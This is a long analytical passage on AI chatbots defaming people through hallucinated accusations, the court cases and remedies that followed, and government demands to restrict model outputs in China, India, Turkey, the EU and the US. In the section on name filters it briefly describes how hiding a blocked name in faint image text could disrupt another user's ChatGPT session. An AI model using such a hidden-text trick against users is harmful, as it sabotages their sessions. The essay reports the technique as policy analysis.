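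Preventing false accusations is a legitimate aim, so the disputes are mostly about who is at fault when no person wrote the accusation, and what the AI company should do once it learns of it.

### How a model comes to accuse someone

Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, explain that ChatGPT predicts likely text and doesn't look facts up. If a user asks for a summary of a lawsuit the model has never seen, it can follow the usual pattern of a defendant and an accusation. When the dispute concerns an organisation's money, the accusation is often embezzlement, and the model can name as the defendant someone who is often mentioned alongside the organisation. Predicting text doesn't involve checking whether the event happened.

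Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such errors are partly statistical. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Most tests of models also give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards developers for building models that guess. Models are probably more prone to invent facts about private people than about celebrities, because few texts mention private people.

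Connecting a model to a search engine reduces pure invention, but the model can still attach one person's record to another. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom a chatbot described as a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he wrote about. Something similar may have happened to James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to the complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said that Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene had gone into a prison to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence.

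A user's question can also lead a model to make a false accusation. In November 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained about how Google's Gemma model answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that Gemma said yes and listed news articles in support. Neither the accusation nor the articles existed. People mostly write such a question when there is an accusation to discuss, so text describing one is a likely continuation.

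### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The best-known ruling on the effect of these notices is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. The answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host who speaks for the foundation, had been accused of embezzling its money. Walters sued in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

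One of her grounds was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also stresses Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed it.

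Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't have this effect, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" and then repeats the rumour (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

A German court, by contrast, rejected a similar defence. Two Munich publishers had found that when someone searched for them with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, an AI Overview confused them with other companies and linked them to fraud. According to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*, a regional court held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 and set fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of its order. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the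 overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal, and UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes the ruling as preliminary.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Cason considered one expert reader who had not believed the answer, while the Munich judges considered anyone who might type a company's name into a search engine.

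The Munich reasoning is more convincing for ordinary users. A general disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the reader find the false one. Even partial belief can do a lot of damage, since a homeowner who thinks there is only a 30% chance that a solar company is in legal trouble may still choose a different company. OpenAI warned in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that invented statements can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. A specific caveat, such as that the model can't open the lawsuit the user asked about, is more useful because the user then knows not to rely on any summary that follows.

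American judges haven't settled how far disclaimers protect AI companies. Google has cited its disclaimers in defending claims by Keene in Chicago and the activist Robby Starbuck in Delaware. In 2026, the judges in both cases allowed claims to proceed without deciding that question, because nobody had yet established which warnings users had seen.

### Fault when the speaker has no state of mind

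In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer explain why Section 230 doesn't protect a company whose own model generates the falsehood. The claimant still has to prove fault, and a public figure has to prove actual malice under *Sullivan*, which means knowing or reckless falsehood.

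This rule is awkward to apply to a chatbot, because a court can't question a model about what it believed and nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. The American think tank AEI reports that Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. If courts looked only at the moment the model produced the text, a public figure could almost never win.

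Starbuck's case against Google shows how a court can consider what a company had been told before its model produced a false statement. Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, which included false claims that he had sexually assaulted women, shot a man and taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He had complained to Google on X in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department had received two letters from him by 12 August 2025, two days before the first output.

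On 24 July 2026 the Delaware court refused to dismiss the suit. The judge's opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), requires Starbuck to show eventually that particular people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Starbuck could show this if the letters identified the false claims and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. Neither Google nor Starbuck had shown the court what the letters said.

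The ruling doesn't establish that any of this happened. Delaware courts let a claim proceed if success is possible, and for this motion Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory. The judge allowed Starbuck to rely on a chatbot's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered a bias against him. Those statements are very weak evidence, since a model that produces false criminal records can also produce false usage statistics and false claims about Google's motives. The judge put off that objection until the parties have exchanged evidence.

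Under the approach in *Starbuck*, much depends on when someone complained and what the complaint said. Knowing that its model sometimes invents things isn't enough to make a company liable. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing this, and Cason answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. But a company that knows its model keeps repeating a particular false statement, and could stop it, looks much more like a newspaper that reprints a story after learning it is false.

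A model that invents a new accusation about the same person each week falls between these two cases. Google could correct the claim about the riot, and its model might then produce the one about the shooting. Employees would not have known about the shooting claim in advance, but they would know that answers about Starbuck were unusually likely to contain invented crimes. If the company had a simple way to prevent the whole pattern, such as requiring a source for any criminal allegation against him, ignoring the pattern could reasonably count as reckless.

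Keene, who is also a public figure for the purposes of his lawsuit, alleges that Google apologised to him privately in 2025 but kept publishing falsehoods about him until late September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the recent examples include "successful drug/gun dealer". Keene did go to prison for a drug offence, but denies ever selling guns. An exaggerated account of a real conviction is harder to detect than an invented murder, because a search will find sources that support part of it.

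Private claimants in the United States usually need to prove only negligence. This standard is easier to apply to a model because it depends on how carefully the company designed and tested its product, not on what anyone believed. Walters lost on this ground too, since he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. According to the post on Goldman's blog, industry practice is an imperfect benchmark because OpenAI is so large that it partly sets the practice, while smaller companies may struggle to match it.

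Blackburn said that Google's flagship model, Gemini, didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question as Gemma, which she took as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem. Her argument has some force, but Gemma is a much smaller model, so the difference may come from its size as well as from missing safeguards.

European claimants can sometimes get false statements stopped or corrected without proving fault. German courts can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that they were careless. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors.

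### Private people, companies and politicians

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a GDPR complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. The Irish authority later took over as lead regulator, and the complaint was still pending after a year and eight months, according to noyb's case page.

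Holmen may find it hard to show that anyone else saw the story. He fears that someone could read it and believe it, especially because the answer also contained true details about his life. A defamation court would usually require proof that someone else had read the story, but the GDPR's duty of accuracy does not. A regulator still has to decide how that duty applies to a model that generates a false sentence on request without necessarily storing it as a record.

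A company can't use the GDPR in this way because the regulation protects only individuals. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in March 2025. The company says that Google's AI Overviews displayed a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it over its sales practices. PPC Land reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers explained they had seen the claim on Google.

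Wolf River has unusually concrete evidence of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who ended a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had told them the claim was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it. The judge did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the case is much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River has documented losses and doesn't appear to be a public figure.

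Walters, by contrast, conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. A company has a weaker interest in its reputation than a person does because it has no dignity to lose, but its case isn't always weaker. It can show a court its cancelled contracts, while someone whose neighbours have quietly stopped inviting them to dinner has no similar evidence of harm.

As a serving politician, Blackburn would have to prove actual malice under American law, and she didn't sue. But she sits on the Senate committee that had just questioned a Google representative about its models' false statements. Within days of her first letter, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Blackburn got the quickest response of the claimants despite facing the heaviest burden of proof, while Holmen was still waiting for a decision in late 2026.

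The argument in *Sullivan* that libel suits can silence true statements still has some force here, because developers can be intimidated even if their models can't. If labs had to pay damages for every mistake about a politician, the cheapest precaution would be to stop their models from discussing politicians, and users would lose accurate answers about the people who govern them. This is a good reason to keep some limit on damages, even though a test based on what the speaker knew doesn't apply well to a model.

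The argument that politicians accept scrutiny and can answer their critics is less persuasive when an accusation comes from a chatbot, because each response goes to one user in private. Blackburn could call a press conference, but she could not find out who had read the accusation. Only the company's records, if it keeps them, could show that.

Neither argument justifies leaving a known falsehood in place. A newspaper's correction may embarrass a journalist or discourage the next investigation, but there was no investigation behind the rape accusation that Gemma fabricated. A lab should therefore correct a proven falsehood for a senator as readily as for a private citizen or a solar company. The claimant's status should matter mainly when they also seek compensation.

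### Correcting, suppressing, withdrawing and paying

Correction is the best remedy when it works. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's internet access. That helps Holmen, but it doesn't show that the underlying model has changed, and the falsehood might return in a product without search. Search-based products can also repeat an error. In the Munich case, PPC Land reports, a search on 10 February 2026 produced a similar false overview after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning. A company that says it has corrected an error therefore needs to test the correction with many differently worded questions, and test it again when it changes the model.

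Suppressing a name is much easier than correcting a false statement about a person. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online. Such blocks can be crude. In late November of that year, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Whatever they had asked, the answer broke off with an error message. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT soon began writing it again.

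Several other names stopped ChatGPT, as Benj Edwards reported in *Ars Technica* that December. They included Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Blocking Hood's name kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story about bribery, but also from saying that he had exposed the bribery. Nor could it answer voters' questions about his record as mayor.

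A filter that matches names can't distinguish between people who share a name. A David Mayer who asked ChatGPT for help with his CV would have received an error message, and so would a teacher who asked it to sort a class list that included a David Mayer. A block on the name would also have covered both the theatre historian David Mayer, who died in 2023, and the wanted militant whose use of his name as an alias had caused him problems for years.

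The filters also created a security problem. Edwards described how someone could interrupt another user's session by hiding a blocked name in faint text inside an image. Because the error message gave no reason, some users concluded that a member of the Rothschild family with a similar name had demanded the block, which he denied. The filters didn't apply to OpenAI's developer interface, so products built on the same models could still write the names and any false claims about the people named.

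Withdrawing a model affects far more users and may not stop the falsehood. Android Authority reports that when Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, it said it had never meant the model for consumers' factual questions and kept it available to developers through a programming interface. Developers had also downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and could run copies that Google didn't control. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office therefore argued in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that the removal had contained nothing. That criticism is fair, but Blackburn demanded that Google shut down its AI models completely until it could control them. A shutdown would take accurate answers away from every user without recalling the downloaded copies of Gemma.

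Damages don't directly change the answers other users get, and they compensate for losses that a correction can't undo, such as Wolf River's cancelled contracts. But it is hard to choose an amount that makes companies fix errors without making them avoid whole subjects. The sums are also uncertain. Keene's amended complaint, for example, gives a minimum of $2.5 million in one place and what looks like $250 million in another. By late 2025 no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, an article in *The Verge*.

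Linking damages to an earlier request for correction would help, because it would give claimants a reason to complain early and companies a reason to answer. Cason held that Walters couldn't recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, the ABA Journal reports. Such a rule would work only if companies gave people a simple way to complain, since someone like Holmen can't count on an employee replying to a post that tags the chief executive on X.

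Private settlements can have wider effects than awards of damages. Before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on "ideological and political bias" in its AI. A correction would have affected only answers about Starbuck, but an adviser on political bias could influence what the chatbot tells every user about politics.

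## Governments' complaints and demands about model outputs

Senator Blackburn got a model withdrawn without going to court, and a government has more tools than one senator. It can pass a content law, require its approval before models are released, obtain a court order, send a regulator's letter, attach conditions to the AI it buys, or apply pressure in private. Article 19 requires the same justification for all of these, but they differ in how much users can find out about a restriction and how easily anyone can challenge it.

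At a forum in November 2024, Alex Warofka of Meta predicted that governments would want models to stop criticising them. According to *Event Summary* (Prabu and Ross, 2024), he thought that resisting such demands would take new thinking because on social media, by contrast, it is very clear that users wrote the content.

### Content laws and approval before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to respect people's reputations and privacy. It forbids output that damages the national image, incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads ethnic hatred. The article groups harms to people, such as those caused by ethnic hatred or a leaked medical record, with damage to the national image, which harms a state's standing. A lab could have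 good reasons of its own to follow the rules on hatred and privacy and still find no legitimate aim behind the rule on the national image.

TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, turned these rules into tests. A provider must compile a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and no more than 5% of those on the second. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept this approach. Measuring both kinds of error is good practice, but the figures only show how reliably the model follows the lists, so refusing a question about a ministry's misspent budget counts as a success if that question is on the first list.

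Providers in China must also file a security self-assessment with the internet regulator before they deploy a model, according to the Global Network Initiative's *4.3.1 “Hard” Governance in AI Deployment*. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) mentions that officials have tested models to weed out criticism of the government. Advance approval is hard to reconcile with the necessity requirement, because no one can examine whether a particular answer is connected to a threat before that answer exists.

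Governments can exert a similar influence through "safety" benchmarks. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warned at the 2024 forum that their criteria are often opaque, so outsiders struggle to identify and object to restrictive influence.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) ranked six jurisdictions by how well they protect speech in generative AI. India came fifth with 58.5% and China came last with 12%. The ranking comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for broad speech protection, so a government that gives more weight to other rights might dispute the exact scores.

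India briefly tried advance approval too. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics.

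On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. It also warned against bias and threats to elections. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement.

The complaint about Gemini's answer was about Modi's reputation. The answer reported some critics' opinion, and under *Lingens* a politician has to tolerate such opinions. The complaint was fairer about unequal treatment, because the screenshots that started the row showed Gemini avoiding similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Users have an interest in a model that treats politicians alike, but answering all three questions would serve that interest better than answering none.

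The advisory mentioned elections, which are a real public function, though Gemini's answer misled nobody about how to vote. On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India. The company had planned such limits since December 2023, so the advisory may not have caused them. Under the restrictions, voters could lose useful answers to practical questions about the election.

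### Court orders and national blocks

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court ordered restrictions on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In reply to users' questions, Grok had posted vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and to the Prophet Muhammad. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said that the case was based on about 50 posts and that the court's stated purpose was to protect public order. A minister said that Turkey would ban Grok completely if necessary.

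Turkey's government defends its insult law as necessary to protect "the dignity of the office". This is almost exactly the honour account of reputation. Atatürk died in 1938, and General Comment 34 protects believers, not their beliefs. Public order is a legitimate aim, but the prosecutor's statement, as quoted by the Turkish news site bianet, refers only to offensive remarks and mentions no threat of violence.

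After an update that reportedly relaxed its safety filters, Grok produced these insults and also praised Adolf Hitler. xAI had good reason to stop the praise of Hitler without waiting for a court, because such praise was hostile to a group of people. But in its statement, xAI promised to remove "the inappropriate posts" and ban hate speech, without distinguishing antisemitism from rudeness about a president. Users in Turkey therefore couldn't tell whether a missing post had broken xAI's rules or offended their government.

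Reuters described the July order as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool, but the courts had blocked Grok posts before. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) summarises an analysis by the monitoring project Expression Interrupted, which found four separate cases:

| Date | Grok posts blocked | Subject of the posts |
|---|---|---|
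| February 2025 | 4 | A deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without the required exam |
| December 2025 | 3 | Alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister |
| March 2026 | 3 | Alleged irregularities in an appointment at a university named after Erdoğan |
| August 2026 | 2 | Alleged fake diplomas from a university linked to the wife of a politician allied with the government |

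These posts resemble MINISTRY more than the insults do. If an allegation is false, the deputy minister it names has a personal claim, like the mayor's, and could ask for a correction. But the courts relied on Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which covers national security and public order, and it's hard to see how a story about a skipped exam threatens either. Anyone worried by the story would be worried because they think less of the officials involved. The December order also covered 177 news reports, which suggests the court wanted to suppress the story wherever it appeared and wasn't especially concerned about AI.

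In September 2025 a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on Grok's whole X account. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that X hadn't carried out the order, and the account was still available in Turkey in August 2026.

Indonesia and Malaysia had a much better reason for blocking Grok in January 2026. People had used it to make sexual images of real women and children without consent, which Indonesia called a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). The victims were identifiable people with rights to privacy, and the images of children were themselves evidence of abuse. X then added technical restrictions to prevent further misuse and comply with legal demands (OECD, 2026, *Grok AI Blocked and Restricted After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*).

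Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), by a British fact-checking charity, contrasts action against these Grok images with the internet blackout that Iran imposed after protests, and argues that only the blackout should be called censorship. That is right about the aim of the action, but the method also matters, because blocking all of Grok took away its written answers on every other subject. A temporary block is easier to defend if the company has failed to fix its image tool, and is no longer justified once the tool is fixed.

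### Letters from regulators and prosecutors

Poland also objected to insults from Grok in July 2025, but its case went to the European Commission. Grok had posted abuse of Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, responded that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". Index on Censorship reports that the posts later disappeared. Gawkowski's argument resolves little, because the people who asked Grok the questions are human and have a right to receive information.

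Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission took Poland's letter very seriously. He cited illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, and noted that the EU's Digital Services Act obliges X to assess and reduce such risks (Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026)). This changes the claimed harm, because hatred against a minority could give the Commission a reason to act, but Tusk's standing does not. Asking an outside regulator to apply a published law is also better than ordering a block, though Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise the EU for defining "systemic risk" poorly. A company that can't tell which risks count may suppress insults to ministers to be safe.

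In the same month, Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of the US state of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, and three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey argued that the rankings might violate a state law against deceiving consumers, and he demanded internal records on how the companies choose what their chatbots answer.

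Deceiving consumers harms people, but it requires a false statement of fact. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and the user had asked for one. A longer answer could have included the facts that Bailey thought the chatbots had neglected, such as Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Microsoft received a letter although its Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone, so even a refusal didn't protect a company from investigation, and the only obviously safe answer was one that placed Trump higher.

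The Dutch data protection authority had a stronger complaint. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, it warned that several chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" because their voting advice tilted towards parties on the far left and far right. The authority was trying to protect voters who might choose a party on bad advice, a concern that doesn't depend on any party's reputation, and users were free to ignore the warning. Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, though, treats it as one of several attempts by officials to shape what people can learn from AI. The authority also urged companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. That demand is harder to justify if a model could instead explain the parties' programmes and link to a tested voting guide.

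### Government purchases and informal pressure

A government can also influence models as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model doesn't comply. After the signing, OpenAI said it was waiting for details but believed ChatGPT already met the standard. Guidance followed in December 2025.

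The order's stated harm is inaccuracy, and one of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders. Agencies need accurate answers to do their work, and no lab has a right to a government contract, so this part of the order concerns whether a model is fit for use. But the order singles out "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its example of a dogma that distorts answers, which hints to suppliers whose complaints will matter. The Global Network Initiative argues in its policy brief that government requirements are more likely to harm human rights when they mandate particular ideologies or political perspectives. The argument is general, so it applies to US government contracts as well as Chinese licences.

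The conditions could also affect what the public gets, because a lab that trains one model for everyone may find it cheaper to satisfy the largest buyer and give the public the same model. The order partly protects against this by allowing political judgments that the user has asked for and by letting suppliers show compliance by disclosing instructions and evaluations. A lab could reduce the risk further by putting any special instructions only in the government's version.

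Informal pressure is the hardest method to document because it may consist of a phone call. Blackburn's case became public because she wanted it to. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that models sometimes invent things, she answered, "Well, then you need to shut it down", and Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, according to Mchangama. Correcting the invented accusation would have been enough to meet her personal claim.

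Public cases like hers are probably unrepresentative. An official who wants a quiet change has no reason to announce the request, and the lab has little reason to admit that it agreed. Any list of government demands, including the one in this section, will therefore overrepresent public disputes relative to private agreements.

### What a company can do about a demand

UN Guiding Principle 23 covers conflicts between local law and human rights only in general terms. Since 2008 the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, has tried to turn that kind of advice into procedures. Independent assessors review each member company every two years, and the initiative's board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort. The individual assessments are confidential, so outsiders mostly rely on a general public report.

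The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* first ask a company to find out exactly what the government wants. It should request a written demand that explains the legal basis and gives the name, title and signature of the responsible official. Where the law allows spoken demands, the company should keep a record of them. By this standard, a minister's post on X about Gemini would only be a reason to ask questions. Under the guidelines, companies should also plan for officials who make demands through third parties to avoid legal procedures, and they should refuse voluntary agreements that limit users' expression in ways that human rights standards don't allow.

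If the order is valid, the company should interpret it in the way that restricts the least expression. A platform can do this simply by removing the 50 posts on the list. But a model may later produce the same allegation in different words, and the court may expect the lab to prevent that. The lab should resist this interpretation unless the order clearly requires it. Faruk Çayır, a Turkish lawyer quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, warns that stopping AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

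The guidelines also tell companies to interpret a government's jurisdiction narrowly. X did this in August 2026, when a Turkish court ordered it to restrict the campaign account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu’s campaign account* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X hid the account inside Turkey, said it disagreed with the order and went to court to overturn it.

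Whether a lab can limit a restriction to one country depends on where in the system it makes the change. A filter that checks the user's location can apply in Turkey alone, and the lab can switch it off if it wins in court. If the lab instead trains the model to avoid the subject, the restriction applies wherever the model is used. The Global Network Initiative warns governments that retraining is difficult and that its effects on rights may be hard to remedy later. It prefers narrow limits on illegal outputs to controls on what goes into a model. Location filters also have gaps, because a lab often doesn't know the location of people who use its model through another company's product. A July 2026 study, covered by ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), examined whether models already apply such restrictions abroad.

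The guidelines accept that challenging every order in court is neither practical nor desirable, and suggest choosing cases by their severity, cost, chance of success and likely benefit for free expression. A lawsuit may not be worthwhile over an order against a single rude joke, but it probably is over an order that stops a model from discussing allegations against deputy ministers, because other courts could copy that order.

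When a lab restricts an output at a government's request, it should tell users what it has done and on whose authority. When X hid the account of İFÖD, a Turkish group that documents online censorship, it told the group which government body had sent the decision, that the basis was Article 8/A, and that the account remained visible in other countries (İFÖD's *Sansürü Belgeleyenler Susturuluyor*). A chatbot could give the same information in one sentence. The lab can then publish the demand, or at least count it in a regular report that lists informal requests separately from court orders.

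In the version of FLYER where the user lives inside the kingdom, these steps would mean roughly that the model writes the flyer unless the lab has a valid order or a clear legal duty not to. If the lab has either, it blocks users in that country from getting flyers that insult the king, cites the law in its reply, and still allows questions about the king's record.

The last option is to leave the country. The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* calls for companies to assess the effects on human rights before they enter or leave, including whether their service endangers users or gives them power they would otherwise lack. It doesn't specify when a company should leave. In some cases, the government will block a company even though it follows the principles.

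In November 2026 the initiative published an account of a discussion among its members and outside experts about demands on AI companies to restrict content and hand over data. The part on data is relevant to the choice between refusing and complying with a demand. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AI companies may keep prompts, whole conversations and inferences about users. Police can also start with a particular prompt and ask the company who typed it. They did this in an American child safety case, and Abdalla considers that request appropriately limited.

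The same method would let a government with a lèse-majesté law ask who had requested a flyer against the king. A lab that refuses to restrict its model but stores every conversation could therefore end up identifying the king's critics to prosecutors. Abdalla notes that governments can obtain only what companies keep in a form that can be linked to a user. Keeping less has a drawback, since participants in the discussion pointed out that stored data also helps with accuracy and safety. In a country that jails people for insults, a lab should decide how long it keeps political conversations before it decides how freely its model will answer.

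The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, a summary of its longer brief, recommends that companies include AI safety staff when assessing government demands. These staff would know whether a filter can do what an order requires, and they are the most likely to receive a political request described as a safety problem.

### Reasons to comply

The best argument for compliance is democratic. Suppose an elected parliament bans the publication of opinion polls in the last days before an election, and independent courts uphold the ban. A lab's managers may think the law unwise, but nobody in that country elected them. Under General Comment 34, such a ban may be permissible, and a foreign company that ignored it would be substituting its own view for the voters'.

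This argument is weaker when a law protects the people in power from criticism, because voters need the criticism to decide whether to keep them. Erdoğan's election wins don't show that voters agreed to hear less criticism of him. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him of insulting the president on Facebook, and it called on Turkey to bring the law into line with the Convention. Turkey joined the Convention voluntarily, so a company that reads the insult law narrowly is holding the state to its own commitment. National courts sometimes reject government limits on speech too. Shashank Mohan of India's Center for Communication Governance told the 2024 forum that Indian judges had struck down a rule that made social media companies remove "misinformation".

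Employees' safety deserves more weight than outsiders tend to give it. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, hadn't handed over messages in a criminal case. Brazil is a democracy, and the risk is worse where courts aren't independent. The Global Network Initiative tells companies to protect the safety and liberty of their staff when applying its principles. A lab shouldn't ask a local sales manager to go to prison over a model's output. But this argument applies only to labs with staff in the country, and a lab that foresees the problem can keep its staff elsewhere. Some governments try to prevent that, including Turkey, which since 2020 has required large social networks to appoint a local representative.

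Finally, local users may lose the whole service if the company refuses a government's demand. Alex Walden of Google told the 2024 forum that keeping services available is part of the company's commitment to free expression. A student in Ankara who can't get Grok's jokes about Erdoğan can still ask it about chemistry, foreign news or the constitution, but a total ban would end that too. Complying can be better for users if the restriction is small and they know about it.

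Turkey's recent record raises doubts about whether such restrictions stay small. In October 2026, 21 rights groups urged X and other platforms to resist orders against hundreds of accounts belonging to journalists, academics and activists, though the government cited public safety (Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026)). bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) reports that by early December Turkey had issued nearly 5,000 blocking orders in three months, more than in the previous decade. X's compliance may have encouraged the government, or the government may have wanted more control anyway and would have banned X if it had refused. The numbers can't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against assuming that a government will be satisfied with its first request. A lab that complies to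 keep its service available should therefore decide beforehand which demands it would refuse.

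## What labs' rules say and what their models refuse

A model can refuse to criticise a government even if that government has never contacted the lab. Some refusals follow from the lab's written rules, and others result from training though no rule requires them.

Labs publish their rules in two main forms. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the model should respond, and the lab trains the model to follow it. Labs revise both often, so a rule is firm evidence of a lab's position only while it was in force.

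### Whom the rules protect

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) collected the usage policies of eight AI companies in May and June 2025 and compared their rules on hate speech and disinformation with Article 19. Google banned "hatred or hate speech" without naming the groups it protected. Anthropic listed race, religion, gender and several other attributes, but ended the list with "any other identifying trait". OpenAI and Meta prohibited misinformation or disinformation without defining it. xAI had no rule on either subject and only asked users not to mislead people about the nature and source of its outputs.

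None of the companies with such rules fully explained which harms they wanted to prevent, although Anthropic mentioned elections and Google mentioned health. In February 2024, the same think tank had criticised broad and vague rules in its first review, which covered six systems.

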